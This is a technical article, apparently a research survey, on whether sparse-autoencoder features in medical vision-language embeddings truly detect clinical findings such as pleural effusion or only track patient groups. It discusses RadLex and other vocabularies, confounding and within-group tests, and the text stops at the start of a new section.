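# Do features in medical vision-language embeddings match clinical concepts? Interpretability tests against RadLex and other vocabularies

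## Image-text embeddings, sparse features and clinical vocabularies

Medical vision-language models are neural networks that turn medical images and clinical text into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space where they can be compared. Developers can train these models on hospitals' large collections of images and written reports without asking radiologists to label anything by hand. The embeddings are useful for classification and for finding similar cases, but the hundreds of numbers in each one have no names. Interpretability researchers therefore break embeddings into simpler components, called features, and attach clinical terms to them. Some take the terms from a controlled vocabulary such as RadLex, the lexicon of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

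The label "pleural effusion" is true in the full sense for a feature in a chest X-ray model if the feature's activation depends on the effusion itself, which is excess fluid between the membranes that line the lung and the chest wall. Such a feature, called a concept detector, activates differently for two otherwise similar patients of whom only one has an effusion. The images with the highest activation are not enough to confirm the label, even if they all show effusions, because the feature might respond to a population mode, meaning a common type of patient. For example, effusions are frequent among people lying in intensive care, so a feature that responds to those patients would have much the same top images.

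Even a perfect detector is limited by what the image shows. Jones explains in *Pleural effusion* that clinicians usually reserve the term for some kinds of pleural fluid and discuss others separately, although all of them look identical on a radiograph. "Pleural fluid" might therefore be the most specific label that we can justify for any feature of an X-ray model that detects them.

### Training on images and their reports

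Most of these models are contrastive: training gives an image and its own report similar embeddings, and gives mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, introduced the method for medical images under the name ConVIRT. OpenAI's general-purpose model CLIP later used a simplified version of it. In ConVIRT one network encodes the image as a vector $v$ and another encodes the text as a vector $u$ of the same length. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, and the loss for the $i$-th image is

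$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i, u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\langle v_i, u_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the cosine similarity, that is, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles). The formula amounts to a multiple-choice question with $N$ answers, of which the text that belongs to the image is the right one. A second term does the same in the other direction, from text to image, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. In CLIP it ended up at 1/100, and at that value an advantage of 0.01 in cosine similarity makes one text about 2.7 times as probable as another.

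For chest images, Zhang and colleagues used about 217,000 image-text pairs from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of radiographs with their reports. The text in each pair averaged six sentences, and each training step drew one at random. The correct match for an image might therefore be a sentence about an effusion at one step and a sentence about a feeding tube at another.

A contrastive model can classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user embeds one prompt that asserts a finding and one that denies it, then checks which lies closer to the image. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* describes using these paired prompts for CT-CLIP, a chest CT model, because a single scan may show several abnormalities. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated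 chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, trained a model on chest X-rays without explicit labels, and on an outside dataset it beat a fully supervised model on three of eight pathologies. So the embedding as a whole can hold the information needed to recognise a finding, but zero-shot accuracy does not show whether any single component of it corresponds to that finding.

Since the text is the only supervision, its omissions shape the embedding. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) explain how this happens with ordinary photographs in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. A caption mentions the most salient object and leaves out most of the rest. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it does best by encoding whatever captions usually mention. The researchers supported this explanation by varying the number of attributes in the captions of artificial digit images while keeping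 the images the same, and by training CLIP models on altered captions.

If the same holds in radiology, embeddings will favour what radiologists habitually write down, and visible properties that reports omit will be represented poorly or only by accident. Reports also contain information that is not in the image. One report in the corpus used in *RadLex Normalization in Radiology Reports* (Datta, Godfrey-Stovall and Roberts, 2020) describes a thickening as "stable", a judgement that requires an earlier examination. The survey *Medical Vision Language Pretraining* (Shrestha, Amgain and colleagues, 2023) relays the point that the "findings" section of a report mostly describes the image, while the "impression" section draws conclusions from it.

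However, an embedding can encode image properties that are absent from the report, because the loss does not restrict the encoder to findings. For example, if sentences about effusions tend to accompany images from a portable machine, encoding the signs of a portable machine also helps to pick the right sentence.

Two patients in the same training batch may both have effusions, but the contrastive loss still treats one patient's report as a wrong answer for the other's image. Shrestha and colleagues consider these false negatives worse in medicine than elsewhere, because healthy and common cases dominate the datasets and because one patient often has several conditions. The loss pushes apart images that share a finding, which presumably leaves the encoder to rely on whatever else distinguishes the two patients. *MedCLIP* (2022) instead decouples images from texts in training and scores their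 similarity by shared medical concepts, so a report from another patient can count as a partial match.

### The modality gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of the shared space. They found the same in models for other kinds of data, including medical images, so a radiograph with an effusion generally does not lie right beside the words "pleural effusion". They measured this separation, called the modality gap, as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. In CLIP, where every vector has length 1, the distance is 0.82.

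The gap can persist under the loss function because, for a given image, adding the same offset to every text vector changes every similarity in the formula by the same amount. The change therefore cancels, apart from the effect of rescaling the vectors to length 1. Zero-shot classification is similarly unaffected, because it only compares one text with another.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between image and text embeddings. Liang and colleagues trace it to the start of training. A neural network maps its inputs into a narrow cone even with random weights, and the two encoders begin in different cones, which the contrastive loss then keeps apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation without these initial conditions in which the gap still existed at the end of training, and attributes it to the contrastive loss itself. Schrodi and colleagues also saw a gap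 develop when there was none at the start, but they attribute it to the imbalance of information between images and captions.

For naming features, the consequences matter more than the cause. Schrodi and colleagues compared how object classes rank as neighbours of one another in image embeddings and in text embeddings. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means reversed ones, nine of ten comparisons scored about 0.50, the average for two unrelated rankings. They tested everyday objects and general models, but the result is still a reason not to assume that two terms with similar text embeddings stand for images with similar embeddings.

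Embeddings of medical images cluster more tightly than those of photographs. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured this with the length $R$ of the average embedding, which is near 0 when the vectors point in all directions and 1 when they all coincide. The table gives their values for images.

| Model | Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | Everyday photographs (COCO-QA) |
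|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.970 | 0.691 |
| SigLIP | 0.974 | 0.702 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.910 | 0.739 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.735 | 0.638 |

The square of $R$ is the average cosine similarity between two images, so two chest X-rays have a similarity of about 0.94 on average in CLIP and about 0.54 in MedSigLIP, a model with medical training. Any difference between patients with and without an effusion must fit into the small remainder. Medical images are not always more crowded than everyday ones. In MedSigLIP, images of indoor scenes, at 0.790, are more crowded than chest X-rays.

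Restrepo and colleagues also moved the image and text embeddings towards each other and trained a linear classifier (a linear probe) on the shifted vectors. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Closing part of the gap between the embeddings improved performance. Closing all of it sometimes reduced performance slightly, especially for the medical models on retinal photographs, perhaps because the shift removes information that only one modality carries.

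### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an embedding rarely has a clinical meaning, because individual units of a neural network tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a CLIP unit that activates for both cellphones and rulers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than dimensions stores each concept as a direction across many dimensions. This works because a space of several hundred dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, and only a few concepts apply to any one image.

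A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few active features drawn from a large learned set. In the basic form set out by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who worked on language models, an encoder turns the embedding $x$ into a longer vector of activations $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

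$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the matrices $W$ contain learned weights, and the vectors $b$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero; a larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser result. Each feature has an activation $z_j$ for every image and a fixed direction in embedding space, the $j$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. An SAE eight times as wide as a 512-number embedding has 4,096 features, and TopK with $k = 20$ uses at most 20 of them to describe any one image.

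Researchers first judge an SAE by three numbers. $L_0$ is the average number of active features per input. The fraction of variance unexplained is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the embeddings around their mean. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean (*Mind the Tail*, 2026). Many papers report the complement, variance explained. The third number is the count of dead features, which never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues had up to 90% dead features when they took no steps to prevent them, and 7% in their largest SAE after they changed how they initialized the encoder and added a loss term that puts dead features to use.

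Some papers also report the cosine similarity between an embedding and its reconstruction, which can be misleading for chest X-rays. With $R$ at 0.970, as in CLIP, an SAE that returned the average embedding for every patient would score 0.97 but explain none of the variance.

An SAE can score well on all of these measures without having meaningful features. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each region of the space its own feature but would have no interesting structure. A medical SAE of moderate width could do something similar on a smaller scale by using its features to represent groups of similar patients.

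Other measures assess the features themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* proposes a score for monosemanticity, the degree to which a unit responds to only one concept. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. In the CLIP layers studied, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best feature of one type of SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the SAE had no more features than the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. In a user study, participants judged which of two sets of images was more focused, and their answers agreed with the score 79% of the time. The scores given here are for the best units rather than typical ones, and the images were everyday photographs. The score would be harder to interpret on radiographs, because similar images may share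 a finding or only a body build and projection.

An SAE trained on image and text embeddings together can also reproduce the modality gap, often learning features that activate for only one of the two. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, analysed six general models with an SAE whose loss encourages an image and its caption to activate the same features. The features active in both modalities accounted for the whole match between images and texts, and the single-modality features accounted for the gap. Removing the single-modality features closed the gap without harming performance. In a test on artificial data with known shared concepts, an ordinary SAE matched the true pattern of use with an accuracy of 0.29, and the modified one reached 0.52. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on how they train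 the SAE, and a feature active only for images may have no closely fitting wording.

### RadLex, SNOMED CT and UMLS

A clinical vocabulary is a controlled list of medical terms with their synonyms and relations. RSNA launched RadLex in 2005 to give radiologists a common language for reports, data registries and research. A committee of radiologists and informatics specialists oversees it. RSNA licenses it free of charge and anyone can propose new terms, according to RSNA's *RadLex radiology lexicon*.

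Each RadLex concept has an identifier, a preferred name and often synonyms, such as "encephalopathy" for "disorder of brain". Subclass relations ("is a") arrange the concepts in a tree, and other relations link parts to wholes and diseases to the places where they occur. Filice and Kahn (2021), in *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology*, list 15 top-level branches of very unequal size. "Anatomical entity" has 38,165 descendants, "clinical finding" has 2,230, "imaging observation" has 1,134, and "RadLex descriptor", which holds modifiers such as "stable", has 1,311. More than four-fifths of RadLex names parts of the body, and only about 7% falls under "clinical finding" and "imaging observation", the two branches that hold most of what a radiologist could report as present or absent. When a procedure searches all of RadLex for the best match to a feature, far more of the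 candidates are therefore anatomical terms than findings.

RadLex has barely changed in size in recent years. Datta and colleagues counted 46,657 concepts in 2020, and BioPortal's *Radiology Lexicon* (2025) lists 46,900 classes for release 4.3 of December 2025. RSNA (2025) gives a figure of more than 75,000 terms, which probably includes synonyms or other alternative names. According to BioPortal, 43,060 of the classes, about 92%, have no written definition, so for most RadLex terms a feature can be compared only with the name and the position in the tree. Datta and colleagues also found, when they mapped reports to the lexicon, that some phrases radiologists use have no RadLex term.

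SNOMED CT is a general clinical terminology for electronic health records. Filice and Kahn give its size as 357,533 entries, more than seven times that of RadLex. It defines some concepts by logical formulas that refer to other concepts. TermHub's *60046008 Pleural effusion* reproduces the entry for pleural effusion, the running example. The concept's parents are "disorder of thorax" and "disorder of lower respiratory system", and its children include "bilateral pleural effusion".

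The Metathesaurus of the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, joins many existing vocabularies and assigns one identifier to entries with the same meaning. CISMeF's *Pleural Effusion*, from a French catalogue of medical terms, lists the identifier for pleural effusion as C0032227. The Metathesaurus includes SNOMED CT, but it did not include RadLex when Filice and Kahn wrote. Researchers who have named one feature in RadLex and another in UMLS therefore need a separate mapping to find out whether the two names mean the same thing.

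The vocabularies also classify pleural effusion differently. SNOMED CT's full name for it is "Pleural effusion (disorder)". MeSH, the National Library of Medicine's thesaurus, describes it as a sign of disease and not a diagnosis in itself, in a passage quoted in Rush University's *Pleural Effusion*. The MeSH description suits an image model better, because the fluid is visible and its cause often is not. Neither entry specifies what a radiograph must show for the term to apply. Researchers can use a vocabulary to check whether two terms mean the same thing, but they need other evidence to link a term to an image.

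### Attaching a term to a feature

Researchers have four main ways to name a feature. In the first, correlation with labels, they take images already labelled for a finding and look for the feature whose activation best separates positive from negative cases. Gao and colleagues applied this method to language models using 61 classification tasks, and noted that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, since it can only find what someone has labelled.

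A second way to name a feature is to show another model the images that activate it most, or their reports, and ask for a description. These names can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a language-model feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" received a high score. The equivalent in radiology would be a feature for small left-sided effusions labeled "pleural effusion".

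Nearest-term naming gives a feature the vocabulary term whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction, so it needs neither labels nor example images. It always returns a term, even when the best match is poor. When the feature comes from images, the comparison also crosses the modality gap between image and text embeddings.

Researchers can decompose image embeddings without learning features. They choose a list of terms in advance and write each image embedding as a sparse combination of the terms' text embeddings, so every component has a name from the start.

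## How a feature can match a clinical term without detecting the finding

Correlating a feature with labels and describing its top images both name the feature after a finding that is common among the images that activate it. Part of that association may come from the finding and part from the kind of patient who tends to have it. To separate the two, let $z$ be a feature's activation on an image, let $y$ be 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not, and let $g$ be the patient's group, such as intensive care or other wards.

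A feature purely tracks a population mode if, inside every group, the finding makes no difference to its activation:

$$P(z \mid y=1, g) = P(z \mid y=0, g) \quad \text{for every } g$$

In other words, $z$ is independent of $y$ given $g$. For a concept detector, the two sides differ in every group, and activations are higher when the finding is present. An ideal detector also satisfies $P(z \mid y, g) = P(z \mid y)$, so once we know whether the finding is present, knowing the group doesn't help predict the activation. "Population mode" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. Statisticians would call the group a confounder.

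A pure mode feature can still correlate with the finding, because the covariance over all patients has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(z,y \mid g)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid g],\, \mathbb{E}[y \mid g]\big)$$

The first part is the average covariance inside groups, which is zero for a pure mode feature. The second is positive if groups with higher average activation also tend to have more of the finding. With two groups, A and B, where A makes up a share $p$ of the images, the second part equals

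$$p(1-p)\,(\bar z_A - \bar z_B)\,(\pi_A - \pi_B)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average activation in a group and $\pi$ is the share of its images with the finding. A feature that separates the groups therefore correlates with every finding whose frequency differs between them. Which of these findings supplies the name depends on which ones the researchers happened to test.

### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 chest films, 2,000 of them from intensive care. Effusion is present in 60% of the intensive-care films (1,200) and 10% of the others (800). One feature, the ward feature, activates on every intensive-care film and no others. A second feature, the detector, activates on 80% of films with an effusion and 10% of films without one, in both groups.

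| Measure | Ward feature | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with effusion | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Share of activating films that show an effusion | 60% | 67% |
| Best accuracy in a detection test for "pleural effusion" | 75% | 81% |
| AUROC, all films | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, intensive care only | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, other films only | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, second hospital | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The first four rows are the kind of evidence usually given to support a feature's name, and on all four the ward feature looks like a somewhat weaker detector. Its correlation, from the formula above, is $(0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1 \times 0.5)/(0.4 \times 0.4) = 0.5$, where the denominator is the product of the two standard deviations. For a feature that is either on or off, the AUROC is $(1 + \text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate})/2$. The ward feature has a sensitivity of 1,200 out of 2,000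 and a false positive rate of 800 out of 8,000, so its AUROC is 0.75.

The AUROC of 0.75 comes from comparing each of the 2,000 films with an effusion to each of the 8,000 without, which makes 16 million pairs. In 54% of pairs, only the film with the effusion comes from intensive care, so the ward feature ranks the pair correctly. In 4%, only the film without the effusion does, so the feature ranks the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 42%, both films come from the same group and tie, which counts as half a correct ranking. The pooled score therefore mostly reflects how well the feature separates intensive care films from those taken elsewhere in the hospital.

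The third row gives results for a detection test, in which a judge receives a feature's name and must separate images that activate the feature from images that do not. The figures assume equal numbers of both and a judge who recognises every effusion. This judge scores only 81% for the detector because the detector itself makes mistakes. A score of 75% would therefore not reliably distinguish the ward feature from a real but imperfect detector.

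Pooled scores can also rank features in the wrong order. A feature for large effusions might activate on 40% of films with an effusion and 5% of those without. Its AUROC would be 0.68 and its correlation 0.43, both lower than the ward feature's, so a search for the feature that best matches "pleural effusion" would choose the ward feature instead. The ward feature would match other terms even better. If tubes and lines were visible in 80% of intensive-care films and 5% of the others, its AUROC for them would be 0.88. A researcher with labels for effusions but not for tubes and lines would not discover this.

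At the second hospital in the last row, effusion is equally common in intensive care and elsewhere, so the ward feature activates on the same share of patients with and without effusions. Its AUROC falls to 0.5. The detector's AUROC stays at 0.85 if its sensitivity and false positive rate don't change.

### Patient characteristics in the embedding

A mode feature can exist only if the embedding contains information about the group. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) measured how much information about age, race and sex three encoders retain. BiomedCLIP is a contrastive model trained on biomedical figures and their captions. The other two were trained on images alone, DINOv2 on everyday photographs and RAD-DINO on chest radiographs. The researchers sampled 15,000 patients from each of two public chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14. They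 averaged the embeddings of each patient's images, trained linear probes to predict sex, self-reported race and one of four age bands, and tested the probes on patients not used in training. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over categories. The NIH collection has no race labels, and the researchers did not run DINOv2 on it.

| Encoder and dataset | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, CheXpert | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
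| DINOv2, CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO, CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| BiomedCLIP, NIH | 0.72 | n/a | 0.94 |
| RAD-DINO, NIH | 0.87 | n/a | 1.00 |

Embeddings from the two encoders trained without captions contain more of this information than BiomedCLIP's, so a model can learn it without training on text. RAD-DINO's CheXpert figures may be somewhat high because its training data included CheXpert.

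Askari and Golnari mainly studied privacy. They trained 200 small classifiers for findings on the frozen embeddings, each on a random half of the patients, with every patient included in the training data of exactly 100. They called a patient vulnerable if the classifiers' outputs revealed which of them had trained on that patient's images. They compared each patient's vulnerability with how clearly the probe had recognised the patient's demographic group, after accounting for the number of images, the number of findings, the size of the group and how unusual the embedding was.

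The result was null. On CheXpert, all 72 associations, across attributes, encoders, classifier types and random seeds, met the study's criterion for equivalence to zero, and no partial correlation exceeded 0.035 in absolute value. On the NIH data, six of 28 associations did not meet the criterion for the correlation. All six concerned age and were negative, so patients whose age the probe identified more clearly were slightly less exposed.

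Vulnerability here means being exposed as a member of the training set, not being misdiagnosed, so this null result does not settle whether a classifier for effusions relies on age. In a more relevant experiment from the same study, Askari and Golnari erased the linear demographic information from the CheXpert embeddings. Before erasure, the classifiers called patients with disease healthy more often when they were under 40 than when they were in the largest age group. Erasure reduced the difference in rates from 0.167 to 0.054 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO. The erased directions had therefore influenced the classifiers' decisions, although they may have carried visible signs of ageing and disease along with age itself. The estimates are based on three random seeds.

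A person inspecting a feature's top images may be unable to see what they have in common. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a test on 480 chest X-rays, with equal numbers from each subgroup. Three radiologists with more than ten years of experience estimated each patient's sex, age and race from the image, and a linear probe estimated them from a vision-language model's embedding. The embedding encoded more of this information than the radiologists could infer from the images. If a feature tracked such a property, a radiologist would probably name it after the most common visible finding in its top images.

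### Hospitals and scanners

Images can also be grouped by the hospital or machine that produced them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network trained to identify which of four public chest X-ray collections an image came from, using the image alone, was nearly perfect for all four. The collections may differ in acquisition protocols, scanner hardware, image processing or text markers, and any encoder trained on such images can learn these differences.

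Embeddings seem to reflect these differences. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared 18 public image models, seven of them trained contrastively on images and text, to see how much pairs of models agree on which radiographs are most alike. Agreement depended more on the source dataset and the radiographic view than on the findings.

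Contrastive training rewards the encoder for keeping these signals, as it does for the signs of a portable machine. In a training set pooled from hospitals with different reporting styles, an image's hospital signature would help the encoder match it to its report. By contrast, when one vector represents a whole report, details that take up little of the report contribute little to training, according to *RadPRISM* (2026). *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI* (Obaido, Mienye and colleagues, 2026) warns that the structure of a cohort can lead to shortcut learning unless researchers control how they form pairs.

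The direct way to look for such signals is to train a linear probe to predict the hospital, or "site", but a successful probe can be hard to interpret. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) describes probes on a collection without verified hospital labels, where groupings based on how the dataset was organised were used instead. High accuracy on these groupings does not establish that the embedding identifies the hospital. In brain imaging, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) points out that "site" covers the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited. A probe might succeed because one hospital has older or sicker patients, and some of what it uses could then be real pathology.

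### Why encoded information need not be used

A linear classifier for effusions computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Training gives weight to a direction only to the extent that it helps separate patients with effusions from those without. A direction in the embedding may encode a patient's sex very clearly, but the classifier gains almost nothing from it if effusions are about equally common in men and women.

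In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separately measured how well embeddings encode patient attributes and how much classifiers for clinical findings use them. They tested 24 attributes, ten findings and six models, including BiomedCLIP, on 230,697 frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. For each combination, they fitted a linear regression to predict the embedding from the attribute, subtracted the prediction from the embedding, retrained the classifier for the finding and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

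Sex was the most strongly encoded attribute, with an average AUROC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered the classifiers' performance by less than 0.001. The distinction between Black and White patients had an AUROC of 0.83, and removing it lowered performance by 0.0015. Heart failure was less strongly encoded, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it reduced performance the most, by 0.018.

The size of the effect depended mainly on how strongly the attribute and the finding were associated in the data. Kim and colleagues measured this association as an odds ratio, the odds of the finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among those without it. The absolute logarithm of the odds ratio explained 50.6% of the variation in the AUROC drops. Among attributes with two values, encoding strength explained only another 0.6%.

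The researchers retrained the classifier after each removal, so a small drop in performance shows that the retrained classifier can do without the attribute's linear signal. The original classifier may still have used it. They also removed only linear information, and a small neural network could still recover sex from the remaining embedding with an AUROC of 0.97.

These results are less reassuring about sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than about classifiers. SAE training rewards a feature for accounting for variance, whether or not that variance is useful to a classifier. If sex or scanner type produces large differences between embeddings, training favors giving it a feature. Ablation, which sets a feature to zero and measures the effect on a model's output, can show whether the model uses the feature, but a model may also use a mode feature, such as one that tracks scanner type.

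Odds ratios do set a limit on what a pure mode feature can achieve. From the definitions above, if a feature tracks only membership of one of two groups and the odds ratio between group and finding is $\psi$, with $\psi \ge 1$, then

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{\sqrt{\psi}}{1+\sqrt{\psi}}$$

In the worked example, $\psi$ is 13.5, so the AUROC limit is 0.79, and the ward feature comes close to it. An AUROC of 0.90 would require an odds ratio of at least 81. Kim and colleagues report an average absolute log odds ratio of 0.23 across findings for age split at the median, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.26 and a limit of 0.53. In that cohort, a feature for old age alone could not look like a good detector of a typical finding, but a feature for severe illness might.

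### Stricter tests

The definition of a mode feature implies that we can test for one by computing the AUROC separately within each group. The ward feature then scores 0.5 and the detector 0.85. MIMIC-CXR would suit this test because, according to Kim and colleagues, its patients are skewed towards intensive care and emergency admissions, and 60.5% of its films come from portable machines.

The test covers only the groups that someone thought to define. Suppose that half of the 2,000 intensive-care patients in the example are on a ventilator, and that effusions are present in 80% of these and 40% of the rest. A feature that activates on all ventilated patients and no one else still responds to a type of patient rather than to effusions. Yet its AUROC for effusions within intensive care is 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.69 it scores over the whole hospital. A poor score within groups can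 show that a feature's name is wrong, but a good score does not rule out that the feature is responding to a smaller group within them.

Matching extends the idea to several characteristics at once. For every film with an effusion, a researcher picks a film without one from a patient of similar age on the same kind of ward, taken with the same projection and equipment. The feature must then separate the two films in each pair. Such matches take work to find, and the nearest image in embedding space may not be a good substitute because similarity there may not reflect clinical similarity. In the study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, two radiologists chose which of two radiographs was clinically more similar to a third, and no model's distances agreed with their choices significantly above chance.

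*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of comparison images affects the naming of features. A multimodal language model described each feature from images that activated it, usually shown beside images that did not. A model then applied the description to new images in a detection test. The test was scored by F1, which combines precision and recall, and guessing scores about 50%. The images were artificial faces, tissue slides and satellite photographs.

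Real images chosen for their similarity were worse comparisons than random ones. With GPT-4.1 as the describing model, the nearest neighbours gave F1 scores between 58.6% and 64.1%, compared with 65.9% to 69.6% for random images. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images that differ only in the concept are rare. Their experiment was about writing names, so it is not evidence against using matched images to test an existing name.

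They also generated the missing comparisons. Their program moves an image's embedding up or down along the feature's direction, and a diffusion model turns each version back into a picture. The result is a counterfactual pair, two pictures that should differ only in what the feature encodes. The table compares the F1 scores of the resulting descriptions.

| Images and describing model | No comparison images | Random images | Counterfactual pairs |
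|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, GPT-4.1 | 62.0% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| Faces, Qwen3-VL | 52.9% | 66.9% | 64.7% |
| Tissue slides, GPT-4.1 | 67.8% | 68.4% | 60.5% |
| Satellite photographs, GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 69.6% | 65.2% |

The pairs helped only on faces, and only with one of the two describing models. Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference between faces and satellite photographs to the kind of concept. Glasses or a hat can be removed from a face without changing the rest, but it is unclear what a satellite photograph of open water should show without the water. By this reasoning, the method would suit a tube or a small effusion better than diffuse changes in both lungs, though the study did not include radiographs.

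Even a good score in this detection test would not rule out a mode feature. The test used up to 100 activating and 100 non-activating images per feature, but sets of equal size can still differ in other respects. The description "pleural effusion" would still score well for the ward feature.

Counterfactual pairs can test more directly whether a feature detects a finding if the edit changes the finding itself. A researcher would add an effusion to a radiograph, or remove one, leave everything else unchanged and measure how the feature's activation changes. A feature that detects effusions should respond, but one that tracks signs of a hospital ward, such as tubes or a portable machine, should not. This works only if the image generator doesn't add those signs along with the effusion. A generator trained on hospital data might have learned that they occur together and add a tube with the fluid,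 in which case the ward feature would also respond and appear to pass.

Testing a feature at another hospital requires no artificial images, but it can show whether the feature detects a particular patient group instead of the finding only if the link between the two differs there. If effusions were just as concentrated in intensive care at the new hospital, the ward feature would score 0.75 again. *MedSAE* (2025), which names features of the chest X-ray model MedCLIP, does not establish whether its features generalize across institutions and patient populations.

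Failure at a new hospital is also ambiguous, because a different scanner can disturb a feature that does detect the finding. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found that all 11 blood-cell image encoders it tested strongly encoded the scanner. Part of the scanner effect was consistent with a constant offset, which moves all embeddings from one scanner by the same amount. Such an offset does not change how that scanner's images rank along a feature's direction, but it can push the feature below its activation threshold or keep it permanently on. Researchers who test a feature at a new hospital should therefore first re-centre the embeddings for each scanner, or score the feature before applying the threshold.

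How strongly an encoder retained scanner identity was almost unrelated to how much its performance fell on other datasets (rank correlation about -0.09). A probe for scanner identity therefore cannot replace the transfer test.

### Findings that occur together

One could object that this distinction is too sharp, because diseases produce findings in combination. Heart failure can cause an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pleural effusions in the same patient. A feature that responds to the combination correlates with each of the three findings, but it is still responding to pathology. "Heart failure pattern" might be a correct name for it, since "pleural effusion" would be too narrow. In support of this view, Kim and colleagues found that the attributes whose removal did the most harm were mainly diseases such as heart failure and atrial fibrillation, along with age. They attribute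 the link to overlapping signs in the image.

The objection also affects the choice of groups. A researcher who compares only patients with heart failure removes part of what the feature legitimately detects. Matching on the consequences of a finding causes a similar problem. Doctors insert chest drains to treat effusions, so if every film in a comparison shows a drain, many of the patients without an effusion have just had one drained. Researchers should therefore group patients by characteristics that neither define the finding nor result from it, such as age or scanner. Ward is less suitable, since a large effusion can be a reason for admission to intensive care.

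Most real features probably lie between the two pure types. In the worked example, a feature might activate on 90% of intensive-care films with an effusion and 60% of those without one. On films from elsewhere, the rates might be 30% with an effusion and 5% without. The feature's AUROC is then 0.78 over all films, 0.65 inside intensive care and 0.63 outside it. At the second hospital, its AUROC is 0.63 if one film in five again comes from intensive care. The feature does respond to effusions, but more than half of its advantage over chance across all films comes from the difference between wards.

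Even for the ideal detector in the example, a quarter of the covariance with effusion comes from the second term of the formula, the between-group part, because a feature that follows effusions must activate more often in groups where effusions are common. A large between-group part is therefore not evidence that a feature is misnamed. The name should be judged by the association that remains within the groups, and how much is enough depends on the use. The mixed feature might work well for retrieving similar cases from an archive, where a shared ward and a shared illness are both relevant. For a doctor who wants to know which patients in intensive care have an effusion, the relevant figure is 0.65.

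## Chest radiographs: naming MedCLIP features from labels and example images

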